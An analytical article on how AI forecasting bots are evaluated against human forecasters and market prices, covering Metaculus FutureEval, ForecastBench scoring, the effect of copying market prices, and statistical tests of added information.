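In the example with ten entrants, the one who says 70% has a 10.7% chance of the point if the event happens and an 8.7% chance if it doesn't. That averages 9.9%, slightly less than the 10% from saying 60%. The method's drawback is that luck matters a lot when there are few questions. Even a perfect forecaster facing nine people who are certain of the wrong answer gets the point only 20% of the time. The method also assumes that the events are independent.

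### Bets on one hidden variable

Many forecasting questions depend on the same few events. Suppose a contest has 100 questions about next year's government policy. Each policy has a 90% chance of being adopted if party A wins the coming election and a 10% chance if party B wins, and the parties are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins.

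A gambler assumes that party A will win and says 90% on every question. If A wins, the gambler's expected score is 0.09, far better than any honest forecaster's. If B wins, it is 0.73. The gambler's average is 0.41, which is very poor, but the gambler has about an even chance of beating all the honest entrants. Adding another 1,000 questions about the same policies would not change that chance.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) applies this argument to AI benchmarks. Its example is a model forecasting the events of 2025 from September 2024, when many of the answers depended on who would win the US presidential election. Even if nobody gambles deliberately, when evaluators test many models and some happen to be overconfident about one result, the top model will probably be one whose overconfidence turned out to be lucky. People who choose that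 model for its rank will get worse forecasts than they expected at the next election.

Some human forecasters deliberately choose answers that improve their chance of winning. The winner of a contest about the events of 2022 said that he had structured his answers "to maximize my probability of winning". He also considered how many competitors were likely to give similar forecasts, since he gained nothing from being right along with everyone else. Sempere and Lawsen showed in 2021 that contradicting rivals can improve a forecaster's chance of winning even when the questions are unrelated. There is less evidence about language models. Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether current models make such bets, because the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent.

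Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods, with a different forecasting date for each, so that one election affects only one of the tests. A gambler who guesses the winners of five independent elections has only a 1-in-32 chance of being right every time. Metaculus instead gives less weight to questions whose answers are likely to be related. This helps with obvious groups of questions, but an event like the COVID-19 pandemic would affect almost every question in a tournament.

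### Choosing questions and entering many bots

A forecaster can also gain rank by choosing which questions to answer. If organisers rank people by average score, someone can answer a few questions, get lucky and stop. Metaculus therefore adds up the peer scores and counts an unanswered question as zero. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, one bot answered 51 of the 297 questions and came 41st, and another answered 137 and came 21st. Their average scores would have put both in the top five.

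When scores are added up, rank depends heavily on how many questions an entrant answers. The bots Preseen-Chestnut and Preseen-Atlas had nearly equal averages, 18.26 and 18.25 points, but Atlas came second because it answered 290 questions, while Chestnut answered 228 and came fifth. Entrants can still benefit somewhat from choosing their questions, because skipping a question is better than answering it if they expect to do worse than average.

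Both of those bots carry the name of Preseen, the company that reported the large Kalshi profits. Entering several bots gives a team more chances to be lucky. The 95% intervals for the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide, so luck typically moved a bot's average by about 2 points. If a team entered five equally good bots with independent luck, the highest-scoring one would finish about 2.5 points above its true level on average, which is nearly half the difference between the highest and lowest averages in the top ten. The gain would be smaller for bots that use the same model, because they would tend to be lucky on the same questions. Two good results from two entries would be much better evidence of skill than one good result from twenty.

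A team could also use its entries to cover both sides of a hidden variable. In the election example, one bot could assume that party A wins and another that party B wins. One of them would almost certainly beat every honest forecaster, and the team could advertise that one.

Other tricks depend on the details of the scoring. Metaculus scores numeric questions by the probability density that a forecaster puts on the correct value. Some bot makers noticed that certain answers had to be whole numbers, so they submitted distributions with a spike at each whole number and nothing in between, which people who draw their distributions on a screen can't easily do. Metaculus calls these "porcupine" distributions, and when it discovers the problem, it converts the question to a format where the spikes give no advantage.

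### How FutureEval compares bots with professionals

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, formerly called the AI Benchmarking series, avoid several of these problems by comparing a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. Metaculus selects the professionals, called Pros, for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

The spring 2026 tournament ran from January 7 to April 15. Bots answered questions on subjects such as politics, business, health and sport. For example, they forecast how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Metaculus cancelled 30 of the 327 questions and scored the other 297.

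Ten Pros answered a random sample of the same questions, 99 of which counted. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts and discussion from the bots, which forecast during the last 90 minutes of the three days.

To choose the bot team, Metaculus took the ten bots with the highest total peer scores on the questions that the Pros hadn't answered. This matters because a team chosen for its results on the shared questions would have included bots that were merely lucky on them. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions, and calculated a head-to-head score:

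head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / Pro team's probability for what happened)

A negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros assigned a probability of 80% to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20 means the bots assigned it about 65%, and a score of −1.25 means they assigned it 79%.

The table shows the averages for all six seasons in which the two teams competed. The summer 2026 result is from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), and its interval is estimated from his p-value of 0.935.

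| Season | Bot team's average head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The Pros were clearly ahead in three of the first four seasons. The first four scores show no trend, and the intervals are so wide that the bots' true level could have been about −15 throughout. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, which is much too large to be luck. The change of one point by the summer could easily be luck.

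Neither 2026 result proves that the teams are equally good. On the summer figures, the bots could be anywhere from about six points ahead to six or seven points behind. The spring result also depended on a few questions. The Pros did better on 64% of all the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bot team was behind by 2.51 points on yes/no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but ahead by 3.47 on numeric questions. These figures come from small samples, and part of the bots' advantage on numeric questions may come from their ability to submit a more detailed distribution than a person can draw.

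### Why individual and team rankings differ

Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots individually on the 99 shared spring questions. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, which seems hard to reconcile with a near-tie between the teams.

Ranks exaggerate small differences. The lowest of those nine Pros averaged 20.57 points and the best bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.49. GreeneiBot2 finished lower mostly because it answered 94 questions and the Pro answered 98. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.16 on 71 questions, a higher average than six of the ten Pros, but ranked below all of them. The margin of error for each of these averages was at least six points.

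The other reason is that bots probably gain more than Pros from being combined. Suppose each of ten bots is typically off by ten percentage points in its own random direction, while each of ten Pros is off by seven. These errors add 0.01 to each bot's expected Brier score and about 0.005 to each Pro's, so every Pro is more accurate than every bot. But averaging the bots cancels most of their errors and cuts the extra 0.01 to 0.001. If the Pros have discussed the question and all make the same seven-point error, averaging them leaves their extra 0.005 unchanged, so the bot team has the better expected score.

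The Pros in FutureEval don't agree that closely, but they can read one another's forecasts and comments. The spring data fit this explanation. GreeneiBot2 alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The individual ranking had also become closer by the summer, when Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

Adding more bots eventually made the team worse. In the summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A team would score about −12.08 if it gave a 71% chance to an outcome that the Pros gave 80%, and that outcome happened. In the spring, scores also got worse as the team grew beyond about ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots.

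Combining forecasts cancels errors only if they point in different directions, and many of the bots were similar. More than a third of the spring entries were Metaculus's own, and these used the same prompt and mostly the same news source. If most bots miss an article, the median forecast won't reflect it. A median also gives every bot equal weight, so if ten good bots say 90% and 264 weaker ones say between 60% and 75%, the median lies between 60% and 75%, and the good bots have almost no influence. Metaculus's interpretation is that each extra bot adds less than the last, and that bots with little skill add nothing.

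### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament, held several times a year, in which bots compete directly against the public. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research, also ranks the bot among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, and it came 33rd there too. The other 1,076 entrants all finished behind it, but they had answered fewer questions, which makes it hard to get a high total score. So the bot did better than most entrants, but was only average or slightly below among those who took part regularly.

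Specialised bots did better. In the same Cup, Preseen's AI came third, behind two humans. On August 20, while the summer Cup was still running, bots held five of the top ten places, and a bot called laertes led with 661 points to 621 for a human. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such placings to exhibition matches and doesn't think they establish that bots are as good as top humans. He works with Preseen, so he has no obvious reason to play down its results.

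The spring Cup had only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten notes that luck plays a large role. The results of one bot, laertes, show how much rank can vary. In the spring FutureEval tournament, it ranked in the top ten bots on the questions that the Pros didn't answer, but not on the 99 that they did. A few months later it was leading the Cup. Its maker may have improved it in between, since FutureEval's rules allow updates, but the difference between the two sets of spring questions is more likely due to chance.

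Alexander (November 2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and gave the Metaculus Cup as an example. The FutureEval results are compatible with the bots equalling the Pros but don't show that the bots are better. A high place in the Cup is weaker evidence because the Cup had so many entrants and so few questions.

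### What head-to-head comparison fixes

FutureEval's head-to-head score compares the bot team with a fixed opponent, so the team's result would stay the same if 200 terrible bots joined the tournament. With peer scores, those bots would have raised everyone else's scores. Neither team can choose its questions, and entering many bots helps less because a bot that qualifies by luck is scored on different questions in the match. The questions are also about future events, which rules out most kinds of leakage.

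The comparison is still relative, so if a bot team catches up with the Pros, the bots might have improved or the Pros might have got worse. The Pros may also be using language models themselves. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If both teams rely on the same models, their scores will tend to be close whether the models are good or bad.

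A shared set of questions also doesn't protect against bets on a hidden variable. If 30 of the 99 questions depended on one election, a bot team that was too confident about the result could win or lose the comparison because of that election alone. Metaculus would have to run the match over many seasons to separate skill from luck, and the bots would change in that time.

The head-to-head score also can't separate knowledge of events from a correction like forecaster A's. Metaculus researchers used a fixed formula to recalibrate bots' forecasts from two earlier seasons. This improved the average Brier score on yes/no questions by 0.016, which could have moved a bot up the leaderboard.

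Hiding the Pros' forecasts prevents bots from copying them, but most bots search the internet, and some questions will have a betting market on the same event. A bot that finds the market price and submits it will do about as well as the traders.

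## Copying the market price on ForecastBench

Questions on ForecastBench come with a market price, so a bot doesn't have to search for one. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this public benchmark to compare AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, it reported that several AI systems had probably caught up. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this. Part of their disagreement is about how well a system can score by repeating the price it was given.

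### Dataset questions and market questions

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, describe the original design. Every two weeks the institute releases a new set of questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Each round now has 250 questions of each of two kinds:

- A program writes the dataset questions from templates and public data series. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before 27 December. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each question, for dates between a week and ten years away.
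- The market questions come from Polymarket, Metaculus, the play-money market Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasters give one probability.

The institute draws up the questions ten days before forecasts are due, to leave time for surveying people. That day, it also records the crowd price of each market question, called the shown price. AI teams receive the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, when the shown price is about nine days old.

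The tournament leaderboard accepts systems with any tools and averages their scores on the two kinds of question. The baseline leaderboard covers models that have no tools and are not shown the market price. A preliminary leaderboard scores new systems on dataset questions alone until they have been running for 50 days.

The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on a set of 200 questions. Each first answered 20 random questions alone. From about halfway through, they could read and discuss one another's forecasts and answer more questions. The institute scored the median forecast for each question, which combined eight people's answers on average. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

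### The score for copying

The AI systems of 2026 answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that the institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the crowd's own squared error. If f is the forecast, o the outcome and m the crowd price on the day forecasts are due, then

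adjusted score = average of [(f − o)² − (m − o)²]

This is the score gap from the profit identity with its sign reversed, so a negative number means the forecaster beat the market. A forecaster who submits the market price (f = m) gets zero on every question, whatever the outcome. The leaderboard's market column therefore compares forecasters with the price, although this isn't obvious. It uses the plain difference in scores, which Wheatcroft prefers to a skill score.

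*Beyond Brier* (2026) points out that the subtraction doesn't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because it takes the same amount off everyone's score. But it does set the score at which a forecaster has done no better than the price.

Two further steps hide that point. The institute adds a constant C, the average squared error of the due-date prices across all settled market questions, so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score. Then it converts the result to a scale on which higher is better:

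Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced this index in March 2026. Perfect foresight scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Somebody who says 70% for everything that happens and 30% for everything that doesn't scores 70. An index of 70 therefore doesn't mean that the forecaster got 70% of questions right.

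They also wrote that the index was a proper scoring rule, a claim the Forecasting Research Institute withdrew after a reader objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which isn't a proper score. The mistake doesn't affect the leaderboard, which has the same order as a ranking by adjusted Brier score.

Dominus (2026) calculated the score for copying the market price in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis posted in August. On 11 August C was 0.0769, so copying the due-date price would have scored 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or about 72.3. The shown price is ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 on 3,175 questions, compared with 0.0767 for the due-date price. Adding the difference to C gives a score of 70.93 for copying the shown price. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than that.

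A tournament system with a search tool can look up a nearly current price just before the deadline, so 72.3 is a safer estimate of what it could achieve by copying. Dominus regards 72.3 as out of reach for a copier because nobody was shown the due-date price, but Bastani and colleagues had already noted that models would do better by checking the latest price than by repeating the old one.

### Who beat the price

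Dominus also tested which forecasters did better or worse than the market by more than luck would explain. The test covered 527 entries, each with at least 50 settled market questions. For each entry, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples of its questions, with replacement, and measured how much the average adjusted score varied across the samples.

With 527 tests, some entries will seem to beat the market by chance. Dominus therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sets a stricter threshold so that no more than about 5% of the significant results should be false. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

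The adjusted score uses the due-date price, although Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown. A model that copied the shown price would score about 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, so it could be among the 442. Likewise, the finding that nobody beat the market is based on a later price than the one in the question.

Two entries came close:

| | Adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value before correction | Brier Index |
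|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's AI system, May 2026 version | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 | 75.6 |

If none of the remaining 85 or so entries had any real advantage, about two would still be this far ahead by chance. Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should nevertheless be judged on their own, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its comparison in 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high rank on largely the same data.

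The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 settled market questions, all from one round less than four months before a US presidential election. If several of those questions depended on the same events, the margin of error is wider than the table suggests.

Even a clear win over the price wouldn't show that a forecaster knew more about the events. Forecaster A, who only corrects the crowd's bias, would also get a negative adjusted score, since nobody recalibrates the prices before subtracting their error. Cassi's March 2026 entry was called "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests that the system made some adjustment involving the crowd price, though a name is weak evidence of how a system works.

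### What the price is worth to a weak forecaster

ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 pairs of forecasts from 30 such runs. Without the price, the median index was 51.5, close to the score for always forecasting 50%. With the price it was 68.1, and 29 of the 30 runs improved. But the models would have scored 70.93 if they had just repeated the price.

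They scored worse because changing a good price without good information makes it less accurate. Suppose events priced at 10% happen 10% of the time. Copying the price gives a Brier score of 0.09. A model that randomly changes half of these forecasts to 0% and the other half to 20% gets a worse score, 0.10, so a model this weak does best by copying the price.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seems to have done almost exactly that. Bastani and colleagues found in October 2025 that it had the best market score of any model, ahead of several newer ones. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

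Copying also made progress harder to see. The best Brier score on market questions improved by about 0.015 a year when models could see the price and by 0.036 a year when they couldn't. A model that copies the price has little room to improve its score until it can beat the price, even if its own forecasts are getting much better.

The first ForecastBench results had shown a smaller effect. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on market questions with the price and 0.133 with the same prompt but no price, while its dataset score was 0.138 in both cases. However, many of those market questions hadn't settled yet, and the institute scored forecasts on them by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast, so a model could score well on them just by agreeing with the crowd.

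### Why the superforecasters' index fell

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 by August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the change to C, which is the same for everybody but changes as questions settle.

| | 9 April | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| C, the average squared error of the price | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
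| Sum of the two | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for copying the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The pool of settled questions became harder for the crowd, so C rose by 37%, which lowered every index on the market column. The superforecasters' lead over a copier also shrank from 4.0 to 3.3 points because the formula takes a square root, even though their margin over the market had not changed.

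A change in C can't explain how an AI system overtook the superforecasters, because everyone's index uses the same C on a given day. Cassi first ranked above them on market questions on 29 June because its adjusted score was better. But someone who compared Cassi's 76.6 from August with the superforecasters' 80.3 from April would wrongly conclude that the humans were still well ahead.

Ratios between scores also depend on C. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in April, converted the market indexes of 80.3 and 75.8 back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the best AI's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's value of C, the same two adjusted scores would convert to roughly 0.06 and 0.08, and the AI's error would be only a third larger. The adjusted scores don't depend on C, and Dominus recommends quoting them.

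### The case for parity

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Across both kinds of question, the institute could not statistically distinguish the best AI systems from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur 41% of the time.

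The institute gave most weight to the market questions. Dataset questions suit language models, which can quickly look up a lot of data and calculate base rates. AI systems had matched superforecasters on them by May. Market questions more often require judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first named one to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, though an anonymous entry had also done so.

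The July results are better evidence than an earlier claim of parity with superforecasters, because the systems made their forecasts before the events. In the earlier work, by Alur and colleagues, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. But as *AI Forecasting in 2026* points out, the system answered questions from two rounds that had already settled, so leakage was possible.

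But a large p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. With few human forecasts to compare against, a system somewhat worse than the superforecasters could easily get a p-value of 0.14. On market questions, Cassi's lead over the superforecasters was 0.0047, while the margin of error on the superforecasters' score alone was about ±0.017.

The institute listed similar caveats. The human forecasts were from 2024, and the statistical method linking them to today's questions becomes less reliable over time. The rankings could change as more questions settle, and the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. Alexander's "equal or beat" claim, for which he also cited ForecastBench, therefore went further than the institute did.

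### Good Judgment's objections

Eight days later Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are good.

Good Judgment objected mainly to the baseline, because AI teams can keep improving their systems and entering new ones, while the superforecasters had nine days in 2024 and no chance to update. It says they worked "largely alone", which overlooks the group stage in the second half, but it is right that superforecasters don't usually work this way. For a basic order, the company assigns at least 16 forecasters to each question, twice the study's average, and they revise their forecasts as news arrives.

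A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the EA Forum raised the opposite objection, that comparing the median forecast of several people with a single model's forecast favours the humans, because the median is usually more accurate than any one person's forecast. This objection applies less to Cassi, whose system also combines several models.

It's hard to tell whether the old baseline favors the humans or the AI systems. Superforecasters in 2026 might do better than those in 2024 because they can use newer AI tools. But the adjusted score measures how far each forecaster beat the crowd of the time. If crowds have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade in the markets, the humans had a less accurate crowd to beat.

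Superforecasters surveyed by the institute raised a related problem, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. So many AI systems take part that, as one superforecaster put it, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Early results have already misled people in this way. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April three had dropped below them as more questions settled. Luck is a less likely explanation when systems from several companies reach the same level, although they may all be lucky on the same questions.

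Good Judgment also objected to the questions, including market questions on whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It said these were dataset questions "in market clothing", far from the unfamiliar political risks its clients ask about. That limits what parity on ForecastBench means for those clients, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong. The company had made the same complaint in April, but at that time it also called the superforecasters' lead on market questions "striking" and said the category was the closest to its clients' needs. It gave the market questions less credit after an AI system passed the superforecasters on them.

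As further evidence, Good Judgment cited Metaculus, whose Pros had beaten bots "by a large margin" in every season reported by then. Metaculus hadn't yet released its 2026 results. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the first of the two close seasons.

The institute announced a new human round for autumn 2026, which would address some of these objections, but it had published no results by early December. If people and AI systems answered the same questions, comparing them would no longer require a statistical link to the 2024 human results. Good Judgment wants a larger change, with forecasters updating their forecasts over time on questions chosen by decision-makers. Under either proposal, much of everyone's score would still come from the market price they are shown.

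### What a correlation of 0.994 proves

Good Judgment's last objection was that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were forecasting or just repackaging market prices. It cited the correlation of 0.994, which the new post hadn't mentioned. But that figure is for GPT-4.5, which wasn't one of the systems for which the institute claimed parity in July.

A high correlation with the market price also doesn't prove copying by itself. Suppose half of a set of questions have a price of 5% and the other half 95%. A forecaster who never sees the prices can tell which events are unlikely and which are nearly certain, and randomly chooses 0% or 10% for each unlikely event and 90% or 100% for each nearly certain one. Every forecast is five points from the price, yet the correlation is 0.994. On ForecastBench, half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%.

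Correlation also can't distinguish copying the market price from correcting it. Forecaster A's corrected forecasts have a correlation of exactly 1 with the price, although none of them equals it.

Other evidence strongly suggests that GPT-4.5 copied the market price. It had the price in its prompt and no access to news, and it repeated the price exactly on about a fifth of the questions. Models given the same kind of test without the price did little better than a coin flip, so independent judgment is very unlikely to have produced forecasts that matched the price so closely.

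There is much less evidence about the systems that outside teams enter. Dominus counted how often their forecasts fell within half a point of a market price. The highest share among the top 30 entries was 67%, for an anonymous system called red-lizard. But a system that gives 1% for every far-fetched event will often be within half a point of the price without copying it. The teams don't publish their prompts, so an outsider can't tell whether a system used the shown price, looked up a newer one or reached a similar number from the news. Someone with access to the system could find out by hiding the price or showing it a false one, and seeing whether the forecast changed.

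### The Federal Reserve test

Good Judgment considered a Financial Times test the most useful outside evidence. According to the company, the newspaper compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system was forecasting past decisions, so the newspaper used controls to stop it from knowing the results.

The AI system was about as accurate as the market, and its written explanations suggest why. Before the April 2026 meeting it "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it listed Polymarket and a tool based on futures prices as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet tell where the market was wrong. The system's naming of its sources is better evidence that it used market prices than a correlation would be, although language models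 don't always explain accurately how they reached an answer.

The superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Federal Reserve cut rates, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at one point below 90%. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* summarises an earlier Financial Times analysis, which found that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets on these decisions in 2024 and 2025.

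That is a good record, but the Federal Reserve normally sets rates only eight times a year, so the new test covers little more than a dozen decisions. The gain from extra confidence on each decision is tiny. If the market price is 92% and the event happens, a forecaster who said 100% has a Brier score 0.0064 better than the market's. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster's score is 0.15 worse. Saying 100% is the better choice only if the true chance is above 96%, and one correct forecast isn't enough to tell whether it was.

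The superforecasters might also have been right for the same reason as forecaster A. Markets often price near-certainties too low, so someone who rounded every price in the low 90s up to 100% would have matched the superforecasters in September 2025 without knowing anything about inflation or the central bank. To rule this out, the Financial Times would have to compare the superforecasters with recalibrated market prices.

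Good Judgment gives another example that simple rounding can't explain. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung as traders bet more heavily that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company chose this example, so it may not be typical. An AI system anchored to market prices could do the same by starting from the price and discounting a sudden move, if it had evidence that traders overreact to such news. Good Judgment therefore goes too far in arguing that such a system could never do this because its forecasts will move whenever the market does.

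### Good practice for users, a problem for tests

Using the market price makes sense for anyone who needs a forecast. A company deciding whether to borrow before a Federal Reserve meeting wants the most accurate probability it can get, so it has good reason to use a price set by thousands of traders. An AI system that ignored that price would be a worse adviser.

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market price can still improve on it by averaging its own forecast with the price. Suppose the price is typically six percentage points from the true chance and an AI system's own forecast is typically eight points away, with unrelated errors. These errors add 0.0036 to the price's expected Brier score and 0.0064 to the system's. Averaging the two forecasts reduces the added error to (0.0036 + 0.0064)/4 = 0.0025, lower than either alone. The AIA Forecaster improved on market prices in this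 way.

Suppose a second system copies the price. It is more accurate than the first on its own, since its errors add only 0.0036, but averaging it with the price gives the price back. A company that already has the price should pay for the first system rather than the second, even though the second would rank higher on a leaderboard sorted by score.

The difference is larger when there is no price. A hospital that wants to know whether it will run short of an antibiotic can't give its forecaster a market price to start from, so for ForecastBench's own models, the relevant score would be closer to 51.5 than to 68.1.

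## Testing whether a forecaster adds information to the price

To find out what information a forecaster adds to the market price, evaluators have tried subtracting the market's score from the forecaster's, regressing outcomes on both the price and the forecast, and measuring how much the forecast improves predictions that already use the price.

### Subtracting the market's score

Suppose every forecaster answers the same N questions, and write m for the market price, f for the forecast and o for the outcome. The score gap over the market is

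(1/N) × Σ [(m − o)² − (f − o)²] = market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

The market's Brier score is the same for every forecaster, so ranking forecasters by score gap gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. Any other reference forecast, however inaccurate, would also give that order.

The gap also can't distinguish forecaster A, who only corrects the traders' bias, from forecaster B, who knows more about the events.

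*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a study by the company Vaticinus, shows that such a ranking can reward having the market price in the prompt. On the ForecastBench market questions of July 2024, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, and all 130 combinations of model and prompt did worse. The combination with the smallest gap to the market's score used a version of GPT-4o and scored 0.100. Its prompt contained the market price, as did the prompts of 13 of the next 14.

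The two rankings can differ when forecasters answer different questions. Among 23 superforecasters in the same round, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.36. The difference came entirely from who had answered which questions. After an adjustment for question difficulty, the rankings matched, because the market's error on a question is the same for everyone who answers it.

### Regressing outcomes on the price and the forecast

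Economists faced a similar problem with forecasts of economic growth. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, wanted to know whether one firm's forecasts contained information that a rival's lacked, so they regressed actual growth on both forecasts at once. For probabilities, the equivalent is

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the price + c × log odds of the forecast

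If the forecast adds nothing to the price, c should be zero. Economists then say that the price "encompasses" the forecast. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) uses a similar regression to compare two sets of recession forecasts. In one comparison, the coefficient was 0.63 on the first set and 0.003 on the second, so the second set added nothing detectable.

Letting a and b take any value matters. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, also examined versions that fix b at 1 or force b and c to add up to 1, and showed that these can indicate added information when the free version correctly finds none. For example, Forecaster A's log odds are always 1.58 times the market's. If b and c must add up to 1, the best fit is b = 0 and c = 1, which relies entirely on A's forecasts. If b is free, the regression can fit equally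 well with b = 1.58 and c = 0, without using A's forecasts.

The sign of c can also be misleading. Fair and Shiller give an example in which an early forecast is X, and news then arrives that should change it to X + Y. A later survey moves only a third of the way, to X + Y/3. The best combination is three times the survey minus twice the early forecast, which equals X + Y. The early forecast gets a coefficient of −2 even though it was the best forecast possible when it was made.

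The biggest problem arises when the forecast is close to the price. If d is the difference between their log odds, then

b × price + c × forecast = (b + c) × price + c × d

with "price" and "forecast" again standing for log odds. The data may pin down b + c very well, but they contain information about c only to the extent that d varies. Suppose a test has 250 questions with prices near 50%. If the forecaster is typically one percentage point from the price, in a random direction, the standard error of c is about 3. At ten points from the price, it is about 0.3. A near-copy of the price could therefore easily get a coefficient of 3 or −3 by luck.

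Fair and Shiller tested two commercial forecasters, Data Resources and Wharton. Each firm's forecasts clearly contained information that simpler statistical models lacked. But when both firms' forecasts were in the same regression, neither coefficient was statistically significant, because the forecasts were too similar.

### The gain in log-likelihood

Even a very inaccurate c changes the prediction only by c × d, which is small for a forecaster that nearly copies the price. Measuring how much the predictions improve is therefore safer than measuring the size of c.

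An evaluator first fits the regression with only the price, then fits it again with the forecast included, and compares the average logarithmic scores:

log-likelihood gain = average score with price and forecast − average score with price alone

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. A gain of 0.075 nats means that, on a typical question, the second model assigns the actual outcome about 1.08 times the probability that the first model does.

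The gain is zero for forecaster A. The price-only model is fitted to the outcomes, and events priced at 20% happen 10% of the time, so the model already makes the same correction as A. In a plain comparison of logarithmic scores, A had beaten the price by 0.037 per event.

Forecaster B splits the events priced at 10% into two equal groups, one whose events never happen and one whose events happen 20% of the time. The price-only model gives all of them 10%, for an average score of 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = −0.325. With B's forecasts, the first group scores zero and the second averages 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 = −0.500, so the overall average is −0.250. B gains 0.075 nats per event, and the same is true for the events priced at 90%.

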